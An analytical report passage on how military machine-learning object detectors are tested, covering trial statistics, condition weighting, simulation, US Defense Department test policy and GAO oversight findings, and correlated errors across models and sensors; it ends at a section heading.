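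Those estimates assume that the effects of the conditions add up in a regular way. If fog and forest each reduce detection a little, the model will predict a larger reduction for both together. It can't predict that a detector will work in fog and in forest at two kilometres but fail completely at three. The assumption is less likely to hold for a learned detector than for a radar, so testers should reserve some trials for the combinations that look most dangerous.

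Even with good planning, collecting enough examples of a rare condition takes a lot of recording. Only 24 of the 150 nuScenes scenes show rain in daylight, and Patel and Jung had between nine and twelve of them for each step of their test. They recommend calculating the minimum number of sequences for each condition before recording starts.

### Weighting by the conditions of use

Testing equally often in fog and sunshine helps to find weaknesses, but it gives a misleading overall score if fog is rare in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. The maker has promised 90 percent accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three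 dogs, accuracy is 90.7 percent, so the software meets the target and the second tester would have wrongly rejected it.

Wiesbrock therefore objects to test sets that cover combinations evenly and ignore how often each occurs. The objection is fair if the tester reports the raw average, but either tester could have reached 90.7 percent by weighting the results afterwards. If wᵢ is the share of targets expected in condition i, and dᵢ the detection probability measured there, then

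overall detection probability = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Suppose a detector finds 98 percent of vehicles in clear weather, 94 percent in rain and 70 percent in fog. On a training range where 80 percent of vehicles appear in clear weather, 15 percent in rain and 5 percent in fog, it finds 96 percent overall. In a winter campaign where the mix is 40, 30 and 30 percent, it finds 88 percent. The same trial data support both figures, so a claim of 95 percent means little unless it states the weather mix.

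The conditions also have to be narrow. Wiesbrock would keep dividing them until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. Testers may need to split "fog" into thin and thick fog, for example, and each split adds a group that needs its own trials. *CUBICS* (2026) kept separate estimates for a YOLO detector in each driving situation, which revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

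Testers can label fewer images if they favour those most likely to reveal errors, then weight the results to keep the estimate fair. For example, a tester might label ten times as many dim images as their share in service would suggest, then count each at one-tenth of the usual weight. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points to sampling methods of this kind. It also describes an approach, developed partly at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for estimating the probability that a model misclassifies a random input in service. The approach uses an operational profile, which is a description of how often each kind of input occurs.

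An army seldom knows its next battlefield well enough to give each kind of weather an exact weight, and an opponent may choose to attack in fog. Patel and Jung point to a safer but more expensive alternative, which is to show that the detector meets the limit in each kind of weather separately. It then meets the limit for any mix of weather, as long as each kind looks the same in service as in the recordings. A buyer who cannot predict the mix should pay for the extra trials or calculate the overall figure for the worst mix he considers plausible.

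### What simulation and synthetic images can add

Simulation helps testers find a detector's weaknesses. A computer can render 10,000 foggy forests overnight, and testers can place a tank where no range would allow one or change only the fog. If the detector fails in the simulated fog, they can focus their field trials on those conditions. Seif and colleagues recommend simulation for test cases that would be too expensive to stage.

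Simulation cannot replace the field trials in the zero-failure table, because simulated images are not a sample of what the detector will meet in service. Suppose the detector finds 97 percent of targets in 10,000 simulated images. The statistical uncertainty in its performance in the simulator is only about a third of a percentage point. If a field trial with 100 targets then gives 92 percent, the gap between simulation and reality appears to be five points, plus or minus about five. That uncertainty comes from the small size of the field trial, so another million simulated images would not reduce it.

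Seif and colleagues want testers to measure how results change with realism. In their example, software finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. They blur the video, fly two drones with cameras of different quality, and compare results on video-game scenes with results on real thermal footage from a war. They also suggest that contractors who will not share their data could share summaries, such as a map of where in the image errors occur. In their example, most errors lie near the edges, so a government tester could place more targets there.

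Simulated images can be as repetitive as video frames. If a developer renders 500 views of one digital tank in front of two digital forests, the detector may detect the tank in all 500 for the same reason. Testers should then use tank models and scenes in place of clips in Kish's formula. The 500 images may count as only a few independent trials, even for measuring performance in the simulator.

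## What defence ministries require and what they check

The US Department of Defense (DOD) lists accuracy, precision, recall and robustness to hostile inputs as measures for testing learned detectors, but leaves the required values to each programme. In Manual 5000.101, which governs operational tests of systems that contain AI, DOD (2024) describes developers retraining a model until it reaches the performance metrics “defined during the requirements management process”. A developer therefore has to meet a figure such as 95 percent only if the requirements for that system include it.

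Civil aviation has a public accuracy limit of 16 metres for satellite-guided approaches. A single limit works there because every aircraft on such an approach has the same task. Military detectors have tasks as different as screening video and guiding missiles, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Outsiders may not know which figure applies. The Navy left the criteria out of its public call for the runway competition, so readers cannot tell whether Draper's published results would have met the standard.

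### Writing a requirement that testers can use

A military service usually drafts the requirement for its own equipment. The more important drafts then went through a joint review called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, until a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced it on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university. The manual dates from December 2024, so it is older than the process that now supplies its performance metrics.

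DOD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable or poorly defined. Take an invented requirement, “The system shall reliably detect vehicles in all weather.” It sets no detection rate and no limit on false alarms, it doesn't define a vehicle, and nobody could stage a trial in all weather. A second invented requirement, “The system shall detect a T-72 tank at 1,500 metres in clear daylight”, is too narrow, because a detector could pass and be useless against everything else.

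A usable version might read: “The system shall report at least 90 percent of stationary trucks at 500 to 2,000 metres in daylight, with no more than one false alarm per ten square kilometres, both shown at 80 percent confidence.” If trials are independent, 16 trucks without a miss would demonstrate the first half. For the second half, testers can treat false alarms as random events spread over the ground. If A is the area searched without a false alarm, in square kilometres, then

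exp(−A / 10) = 1 − 0.8

which gives an A of about 16. A programme manager can see from these two numbers what the trial will cost before signing the contract.

Some requirements are clearly worded but impractical to test. Demonstrating the earlier limit of five wrongful reports per million civilian vehicles, for example, would take about 600,000 vehicles. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense tells developmental testers to ask whether a requirement is testable in principle and whether anyone can build a workable test programme around it.

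### Developmental testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the system. Its purpose is to find faults early and give managers evidence on whether to continue. The February guidebook, which covers AI in general, states in its summary that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It attributes this to unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, opaque models, enormous numbers of parameters and a complicated dependence on the training data. According to the guidebook, these properties and developers' frequent changes to their models make it harder for test teams to generalise from particular tests.

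The department's own test specialists hold this view, which is close to the critics' view of learned detectors. They still want to measure error rates, but they do not expect a final trial to settle whether a system is reliable enough. They recommend that testers join a project at the start, follow each version of the model, and help decide how troops will use it. They also recommend formal methods, though the National Academies committee found that such mathematical proofs lag far behind current perception models.

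The September guidebook covers machines that act physically and independently, such as an undersea vehicle that chooses its own course, and excludes decision aids that do not physically act. A program that marks vehicles in surveillance video for an analyst would therefore fall under the February guidebook alone, while the same detector in an attack drone would fall under both. According to the September guidebook, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no human operator is in continuous control. Its remedies include runtime assurance, a safety monitor that can take over from the learned component.

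Neither guidebook is binding. DOD states that the September volume “is not a directive”, and the February one offers guidance based on the current consensus among testers. Formal control over developmental testing depends on the size of the programme. Under Manual 5000.101, the under secretary for research and engineering approves the test strategies of overseen programmes in the largest category. For the other programmes it oversees, the under secretary's office advises the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead.

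### What operational testers must do

Operational testing comes later, when the services' own operational test agencies check whether ordinary troops can use the finished system in realistic conditions. Manual 5000.101 is binding on these agencies, but some paragraphs use stronger verbs than others.

| Task | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|
| Have a plan that identifies the data for training, validation and testing | Must |
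| Use training, validation and test data that represent operating conditions | Should |
| Keep a further, independent test set away from the developers | Will |
| Test the model by itself, outside the complete system | May |
| Enlarge the independent test set over time | May |
| Evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its operators | Must |
| Evaluate the consequences of possible errors | Must |

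The independent test set is the most valuable of these for anyone who wants to trust a reported accuracy. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, so developers can see how each new version scores on it. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 200 targets, and every version has a true detection probability of 90 percent. Chance alone will spread the scores by a couple of points either way. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 94 percent on average. A developer who picks that version and reports its score has gained four points without improving anything. (Real versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

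An independent set prevents this as long as the developers learn little from it. DOD requires it to share no examples with the other sets and to include some outside the range of the training data, but it may consist partly or wholly of synthetic images. If testers send detailed results back after every round, the developers will gradually fit their model to this set as well. That is a good reason to enlarge the set, which the manual permits but does not require.

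Testing the model by itself is also optional, although testers must assess its performance somehow. It makes sense to emphasise the complete system, because a missed truck matters only if it affects what the operator or weapon does. But complete systems are expensive to test. In a trial of 30 drone flights, the mission might usually succeed even though the drone encounters only two or three trucks under trees. A test of the detector on recorded images could include hundreds of such trucks and reveal that it misses most of them, a weakness that testers may never discover if they skip this step.

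The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types until test procedures mature. It covers most detectors. Draper's runway system is harder to classify because it uses a vision language model to match images with written descriptions. A programme manager could argue that this makes it an advanced type of AI, to which the manual does not apply.

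### Approval and monitoring

After the tests, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether to buy and field the system. Autonomous weapons face an additional check under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 edition requires realistic testing and, for many such weapons, a review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. It requires confidence that the weapon will work as intended, and the reviewers judge how much evidence is enough. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

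The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office is independent of the services, approves exceptions to the test manual, but only for systems on the office's oversight list. The manual still applies to detectors in other programmes, but the service that wants the equipment mostly enforces it.

The manual requires testing to continue after approval, while the system is in service, and to keep pace with changes to the model. Dietterich recommends a similar cycle of retraining and validation.

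### Ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how far the Pentagon's practice matches its policy on responsible AI. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, covers six tenets that the deputy secretary set out in 2021, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not an instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The department has signalled that its staff should follow the tenets.

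GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project. Several of the projects are perception systems. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian press summary, lists drone detection for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, target recognition on uncrewed naval craft, and software that searches satellite images for military objects.

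| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Does any requirement match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after fielding? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Does your guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |

The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for a learned detector. If nobody compares its reports with what was there, a fall in its detection probability from 95 to 70 percent could go unnoticed, because missed targets leave no record. The three officials may have been early in their projects, and Czyz confirmed that some projects were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring is easier to arrange at the start, when engineers can still decide which images the system will store.

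The other answers are harder to interpret. A project can lack any requirement tied to the tenets and still have a strict accuracy target in its contract. A team that has identified risks may have tested more thoroughly than one that has found none. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's caution that ten cases cannot show how common these findings are. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher.

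The office that should help such projects is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council where the services could share information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October.

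Without a council, a Navy team may not hear that an Army team's model failed in fog. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies in general to collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### The case for fielding sooner

In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years unacceptable and argued that moving too slowly endangers national security more than “imperfect alignment” does. He had made the same argument about weapons in general two months earlier, saying, “We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk” (quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

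Suppose a unit's present equipment detects 60 percent of incoming drones, and early trials of a machine-learning detector put its detection probability between 75 and 95 percent. Another year of tests would narrow that range, but the new detector is better even at the bottom of it, and the unit would spend that year with equipment that misses four drones in ten. If the false alarms are tolerable, the commander should take the detector now while testing continues.

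The argument is weaker when the bottom of the range is below what the unit already has. It is weaker still when a false report can kill someone, as when a weapon attacks whatever its detector reports. It also assumes that the early trials resemble the battlefield.

The January 2026 AI strategy put Hegseth's view into policy for what he now calls the Department of War. According to GAO's summary, the strategy calls for an “AI first” force, sets new timelines, and directs the department to measure new AI by its effect on the mission. It also provides for a board that can waive testing requirements, although a departmental board cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law.

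Measuring the effect on the mission is sensible because a commander cares more about destroyed launchers than about recall, but a badly chosen measure could hide errors. If it counted only targets found, a developer could improve the score by lowering the detection threshold, regardless of how many false alarms resulted.

### Fewer people to check

Critics of the faster approach point to cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of failed weapons, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save about $300 million a year.

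GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, and that its remaining staff took on more programmes each, some in fields they did not know well. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News reports that the units closed included the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, which had the sort of expertise needed to assess a learned detector.

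The workload per person rose somewhat less than the headline numbers suggest. On paper, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. But Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* puts the number of civilians working there before the order at 82, and staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. By those figures, the load rose from about three programmes per person to about four. This calculation leaves out contractors, and a halt to one support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

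GAO found that programmes left the list for several reasons, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's judgement that it no longer needed to watch them, so the shorter list does not prove neglect. The auditors also credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. They identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of the cuts, though such a case would be hard to find if the people who would have documented it had left.

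For detectors, a programme's acquisition pathway may matter more than the size of the test office. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster pathway that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. Manual 5000.101 still applies, but the test office's staff fear that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes were on the oversight list, and no independent office in the Pentagon routinely checks the other 95 or so. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require such oversight explicitly.

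The reorganisation removed senior civilian posts that had given the test office “more equal standing” with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A junior analyst who thinks 20 trials are too few will find it harder than a senior civilian would to get a general to pay for 60. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts “reckless and damaging”. In September 2026 he and two other senators wrote that the department seemed to have put the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance.

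Owen Daniels of CSET thinks speed and care are compatible. He told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because troops need to know a system's limits to use it well. GAO's advice on weapons testing in general is consistent with this view. In December 2025 it recommended that the department involve testers from the beginning, test in repeated short cycles and listen to users throughout. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. Testing early can save time, since a gap in the training data is quicker to fix before the detector is in 500 vehicles. Early testing also needs more testers who understand machine learning, and the test office now has fewer people for this work.

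### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) relies on principles and has named officers responsible for applying them. Its 2022 principles include making AI systems demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and a policy called JSP 936 sets out how staff should put the principles into practice. The responsible officers in each part of the ministry reported their progress in MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The British arrangement resembles the American tenets, but a senior person in each organisation has to answer for the result. Representative Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often lacks this clarity about who is responsible for what.

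NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a reliability principle that closely follows the American one. Under it, allies should give each application a well-defined use and test it within that use throughout its life. The strategy leaves certification to established NATO or national procedures, so a detector that several allies share may have to satisfy several authorities. Neither the British nor the NATO principle sets a numerical threshold for reliability. Two allies could therefore both follow the NATO principle even if one accepted the detector at 90 percent on its own test images and the other rejected it for missing a 95 percent target on different images.

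## Are the errors independent of one another?

Much of the dispute over learned detectors depends on whether a second look or another sensor corrects the mistakes of the first. When errors are independent, engineers can build an excellent system from ordinary detectors by averaging, looking repeatedly or combining sensors. These methods work less well when errors are correlated, and a buyer who pays for three detectors may then get little more performance than one would provide.

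### Two out of three, and thirty out of thirty

Suppose a drone photographs each vehicle three times and reports a target only if the detector finds one in at least two of the pictures. With a detection probability of 95 percent per picture and independent errors, the drone reports a target with probability

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.993

The share of missed targets falls from 5 percent to 0.7 percent. False alarms fall too. If the detector wrongly reports 5 percent of other vehicles in each picture, it will do so at least twice for only 0.7 percent of them. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms at the price of more misses, whereas the vote reduces both. (A rule that accepts a single hit out of three would miss only one target in 8,000, but would raise false alarms to 14 percent.)

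The same arithmetic is a problem for a user who needs every answer to be right. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that divides each large item into as many as 30 image patches and classifies each patch separately. At 95 percent accuracy per patch, the chance of getting all 30 right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5 percent, so 78.5 percent of items contain at least one error. Reducing that to 5 percent would require 99.83 percent accuracy per patch. A drone that searches a runway in 30 images faces the same difficulty, although an error may only mean that someone has to check a harmless piece of scrap.

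Both calculations multiply probabilities, and this is correct only if the errors are independent.

### When some errors share a cause

If three detectors each miss 5 percent of targets and their errors are independent, all three miss the same target 0.0125 percent of the time. If a tenth of each detector's misses instead come from a cause that affects all three, such as thick smoke, that cause alone makes them all miss 0.5 percent of targets, 40 times the independent figure. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction, here a tenth, the beta factor. The table shows its effect on three detectors and on the 30-patch inspection, where a shared cause is assumed to spoil every patch of an item.

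| Share of errors with a common cause | All three detectors miss | At least two of three miss | Inspected items with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 0.7% | 78.5% |
| One-tenth | 0.5% | 1.1% | 75% |
| Half | 2.5% | 2.7% | 55% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Errors with a common cause most weaken the designs that are expected to reduce errors the most. With a tenth of the errors shared, the two-out-of-three vote still removes more than three-quarters of the misses. But all three detectors fail together 40 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and a fourth detector would barely help, since the smoke would affect it as well. The inspection, by contrast, gets better as more errors share a cause, because the errors are concentrated in fewer items. Stadelmann and colleagues' 78.5 percent is therefore close to the worst case for a classifier with that accuracy.

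### From one frame to the next

A detector can find an object in nearly every frame of a video but lose it for a few frames in the middle. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) found that this happened in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. The detectors it studied compare the image with a grid of preset boxes, called anchors, and an object's score can drop sharply as the best-fitting anchor changes to a neighbouring one. Voting over several frames corrects this kind of miss well.

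Other errors last longer because successive images are alike, as they are for Pai's runway camera. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how ignoring this persistence affects tracking software. Its tracker follows vehicles by linking detections over time and estimating the probability that each vehicle is really there.

In one example from the KITTI driving dataset, the detector loses a distant car for three time steps and then finds it again. The tracker initially assigns a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists. If it treats the misses as independent, each with a 5 percent chance, the probability falls to 11 percent, because three in a row would be very unlikely for a real car. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent, and the tracker is more likely to recognise the car when it reappears.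 Persistent false alarms cause the opposite error. In another scene, the detector reported a bicycle, a signpost and some poles together as a car, with a score of only about 0.15. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that counted four such reports as independent evidence would assign a 99.8 percent probability to a car that did not exist.

Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. The scores below start at 100 and lose points for misses, false alarms and confused vehicle identities.

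| Detector | Assuming independent false alarms | Allowing for persistent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neural network using lidar (laser ranging) | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| Simple learned detector using lidar | 60.6 | 74.7 |
| Camera network plus low-resolution lidar | 33.4 | 46.5 |

With the camera alone, the score was 42.6. Adding the lidar therefore made the system worse when the tracker assumed independence, and better when it did not. Allowing for persistent misses helped much less, adding 0.2 to 1.3 points. Motro and Ghosh suggest that, with the strong detector, few misses were left unexplained because the tracker already accounted for vehicles hidden behind others. These scores measure how much a wrong assumption reduces performance, but not the correlation itself.

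For a drone, it follows that the value of another look depends on how much the image has changed. Three frames taken within a tenth of a second from a hovering drone mostly average out camera noise. Three pictures from different sides of the vehicle give the detector a new background, new shadows and a different outline each time. The second set comes closer to the 99.3 percent in the first calculation, but it takes longer and may expose the drone. (The likeness between frames is also why testers cannot count each one as a separate trial.)

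### Different models on the same images

Engineers could instead give one image to several models. Kuntz writes that the errors of different algorithms would generally be expected to vary independently, so she thinks they often cancel.

Errors in numerical estimates tend to cancel when they have unrelated sources. If nine algorithms estimate the distance to a vehicle, each with a typical error of three metres, their average has a typical error of one metre when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average has a typical error of about 2.2 metres. Missed detections cancel less easily. If a detector misses a tank and passes its results to a route planner, no small error in the planner will correct the omission.

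*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* gives evidence against assuming that models doing the same task make independent errors. The experiments used pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny colour photographs of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training data, architectures and methods of setting the starting values. For each combination, the paper reports the correlation between the two networks' errors, averaged over ten runs. A correlation of zero would mean that the errors were independent, and one would mean that both networks failed on exactly the same images.

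With the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, still far from zero. If p is the error rate of each network and ρ the correlation, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

The letter networks trained on separate data were each wrong on about 10 percent of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1 percent of images, but with a correlation of 0.58 between their errors, both are wrong on about 6 percent. At the same correlation, two detectors that each miss 5 percent of targets would both miss the same 3 percent, so the second would catch only two-fifths of the targets the first missed.

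The networks also shared nearly all their errors in the eighth of the images where they were most confident. The correlation there was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.25 in the least confident eighth when the training data were separate. Few of the confident answers were errors, and some of those errors may come from images mislabelled in the dataset, which would count against both networks. Even so, this is a problem for a system that uses disagreement between models to detect errors, because the two models may agree most often on the mistakes they make with the most confidence.

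The researchers also tried training networks to fail on different images. They could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

These results come from small networks tested on academic datasets in 2021, and modern detectors could behave differently. Research on language models suggests that higher accuracy alone won't make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection of test results and 60 percent in another. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. One plausible reason is that more accurate models get the easy cases right, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard cases.

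Models from two competing suppliers may therefore be less diverse than they appear. If both suppliers adapt the same pretrained model to military images, both products inherit its weaknesses. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines such pairs separately. Buyers should ask where each supplier's training data and starting model came from. In the letter experiment, using separate data reduced the correlation far more than using a different architecture.

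Kuntz's exception to her general statement fits this evidence. In her example of the search in a quiet village, several image models contribute to the result, and all of them learn from labels made by the same soldiers. She presents this as a special case, but models for one task often share data, labels or a starting model. Her general statement is more likely to hold for algorithms that do different jobs with different data.

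*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure that a buyer could request. The score is one minus the proportion of wrong results that all the detectors share on each image, averaged over the test set. If the shared errors average 3 percent, the score is 97 percent. This is the best any method of combining the detectors could achieve. A real system will usually do worse because it cannot reliably pick the correct detector when they disagree.

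Assuming independence also reduces the number of trials needed for testing, but the assumption itself takes many trials to verify. Suppose a system may miss at most one target in 10,000. Showing this directly takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Two independent detectors would each need to miss no more than one target in 100, which takes about 300 trials to show. But a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would double the rate at which both miss. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* calculates that showing a correlation this low takes about as many trials as testing the complete system directly.

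### Different sensors

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to have independent errors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) claims that some pairs have “completely non-correlated errors”. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, the camera should miss objects, while the lidar should report objects that aren't there because its beam reflects from droplets in the air. The paper concludes that the sensors' misses are still roughly independent of one another, as are their false alarms.

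That argument is sensible for fog, but other conditions can make several sensors miss the same target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar software may both fail to separate from the background. A parked tank could present the same difficulty. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared pedestrian detectors. Distance hurt the camera detectors more than the lidar detectors, which depended more on the pedestrian's speed. But every detector did worse when something partly hid the pedestrian.

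A hidden target creates correlation even if the sensors have nothing else in common. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 40 percent of partly hidden vehicles and 2.5 percent of vehicles in the open, and that a fifth of all vehicles are partly hidden. Each sensor then misses 10 percent overall. A buyer who multiplied the two rates would expect both to miss 1 percent. In fact, even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss

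0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325

or about 3.3 percent of vehicles, and nearly all of those are partly hidden. A second sensor is still worth having, since it cuts the misses by two-thirds. But the buyer should measure how often both fail in woodland and in towns, where vehicles are often hidden.

The errors of thermal and ordinary cameras are also only partly independent. A thermal camera does not need daylight, so it covers many of an ordinary camera's failures at night, but a solid roof hides a vehicle from both. Kuntz expects detectors that learn from several kinds of data, such as appearance, heat and metal content, to be accurate and robust on the whole, though she acknowledges that nobody has shown this systematically. Her expectation is likely to hold for a vehicle that all the sensors can see.

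Other shared failures arise after the sensors have taken their measurements. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption of independence holds reasonably well when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring distance. It can fail when software freezes or delays the data, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another. With a calibration fault, each sensor still appears to work normally on its own, but the system may place the camera's detection of a truck several metres from the radar's detection of the same truck.

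How engineers combine the sensors also matters. Many systems merge camera, radar and lidar data into one channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that this works only while all the sensors are working, because mud on the camera lens can spoil the combined data. It recommends separate subsystems that could each keep the vehicle safe. Separation also lets testers count how often both subsystems fail on the same object, which they cannot do with a single network that takes all the data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* tested a simplified version of this by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. The different views reduced the correlation between errors more than the other methods did, but not enough to match independent networks.

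Engineers can learn more by comparing the sensors object by object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for cameras and lidar, and looks for object attributes that explain why the detectors disagree. In service, however, a log of disagreements would leave out the targets that both sensors missed. To count those, testers need to know which targets were present.

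### The same model in every drone

An army that buys 1,000 drones will usually install the same trained model in all of them. A thousand copies of a frozen network are no better than one at judging a particular image. In practice, the drones see a target from different distances and angles, so some may succeed where others fail. But if the model has never learned to recognise a new type of vehicle, sending another drone may not help.

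Dependence between errors affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose 20 air-defence posts each watch for one of 20 attacking drones, with a detection probability of 95 percent. If the errors are independent, the posts miss one drone per raid on average, and the chance that they miss ten or more is about one in 90 million. Now suppose that the posts all use the same model, which detects every familiar drone but none of an unfamiliar design, and that the enemy sends only unfamiliar drones in one raid out of 20. The average detection probability is still 95 percent, but the posts miss all 20 drones in that raid. A commander who knew only the average would not know to prepare for such a raid.

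Units of conventional equipment can also fail together. If a factory misaligns the lenses in a batch of 200 thermal sights, all 200 will point slightly to one side. A design fault affects every unit built, and a faulty clock on a navigation satellite can cause errors in every receiver that uses it. The sensor view is right that shared faults are an old problem in engineering.

Shared errors are often easier to trace in hardware than in a learned model. An inspector can compare a misaligned sight with a good one or with a reference target, then recall the batch by serial number. Every copy of a learned model matches the approved version exactly, so comparing copies doesn't reveal the model's errors. In this respect they resemble design faults, but they are harder to predict.

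An army could install two different models and give each to half of its posts. If each model fails completely in 5 percent of raids, and their failures have the correlation of 0.58 measured for the letter networks, both models fail in about 3 percent of raids and exactly one fails in another 4 percent. The average number of missed drones stays the same, but total failures become less frequent and partial failures more frequent. This helps if half the posts can still protect the target, but does harm if a few missed drones are enough to destroy it. The army also has to train, test and maintain two models.

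Updates have a similar effect. Once developers correct an error, they can send the new model to every drone within days, whereas correcting 200 sights means handling each one. But a bad update also reaches every drone. Installing the new version in a tenth of the fleet first would limit the damage if those drones meet the conditions in which the new version fails.

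## Does measured accuracy hold in the field?

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test in which an experimental missile detector did well until the conditions changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

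This test is weak evidence because so little about it is public, though people still cite it. Simpson's account does not name the model, give the number of images, define accuracy or explain how the program reported its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so an outsider cannot tell which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times later made the test sound more like combat than it was by writing that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes only a switch from one sensor's data to another's. Detectors have also improved since 2021, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

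### Changing one condition at a time

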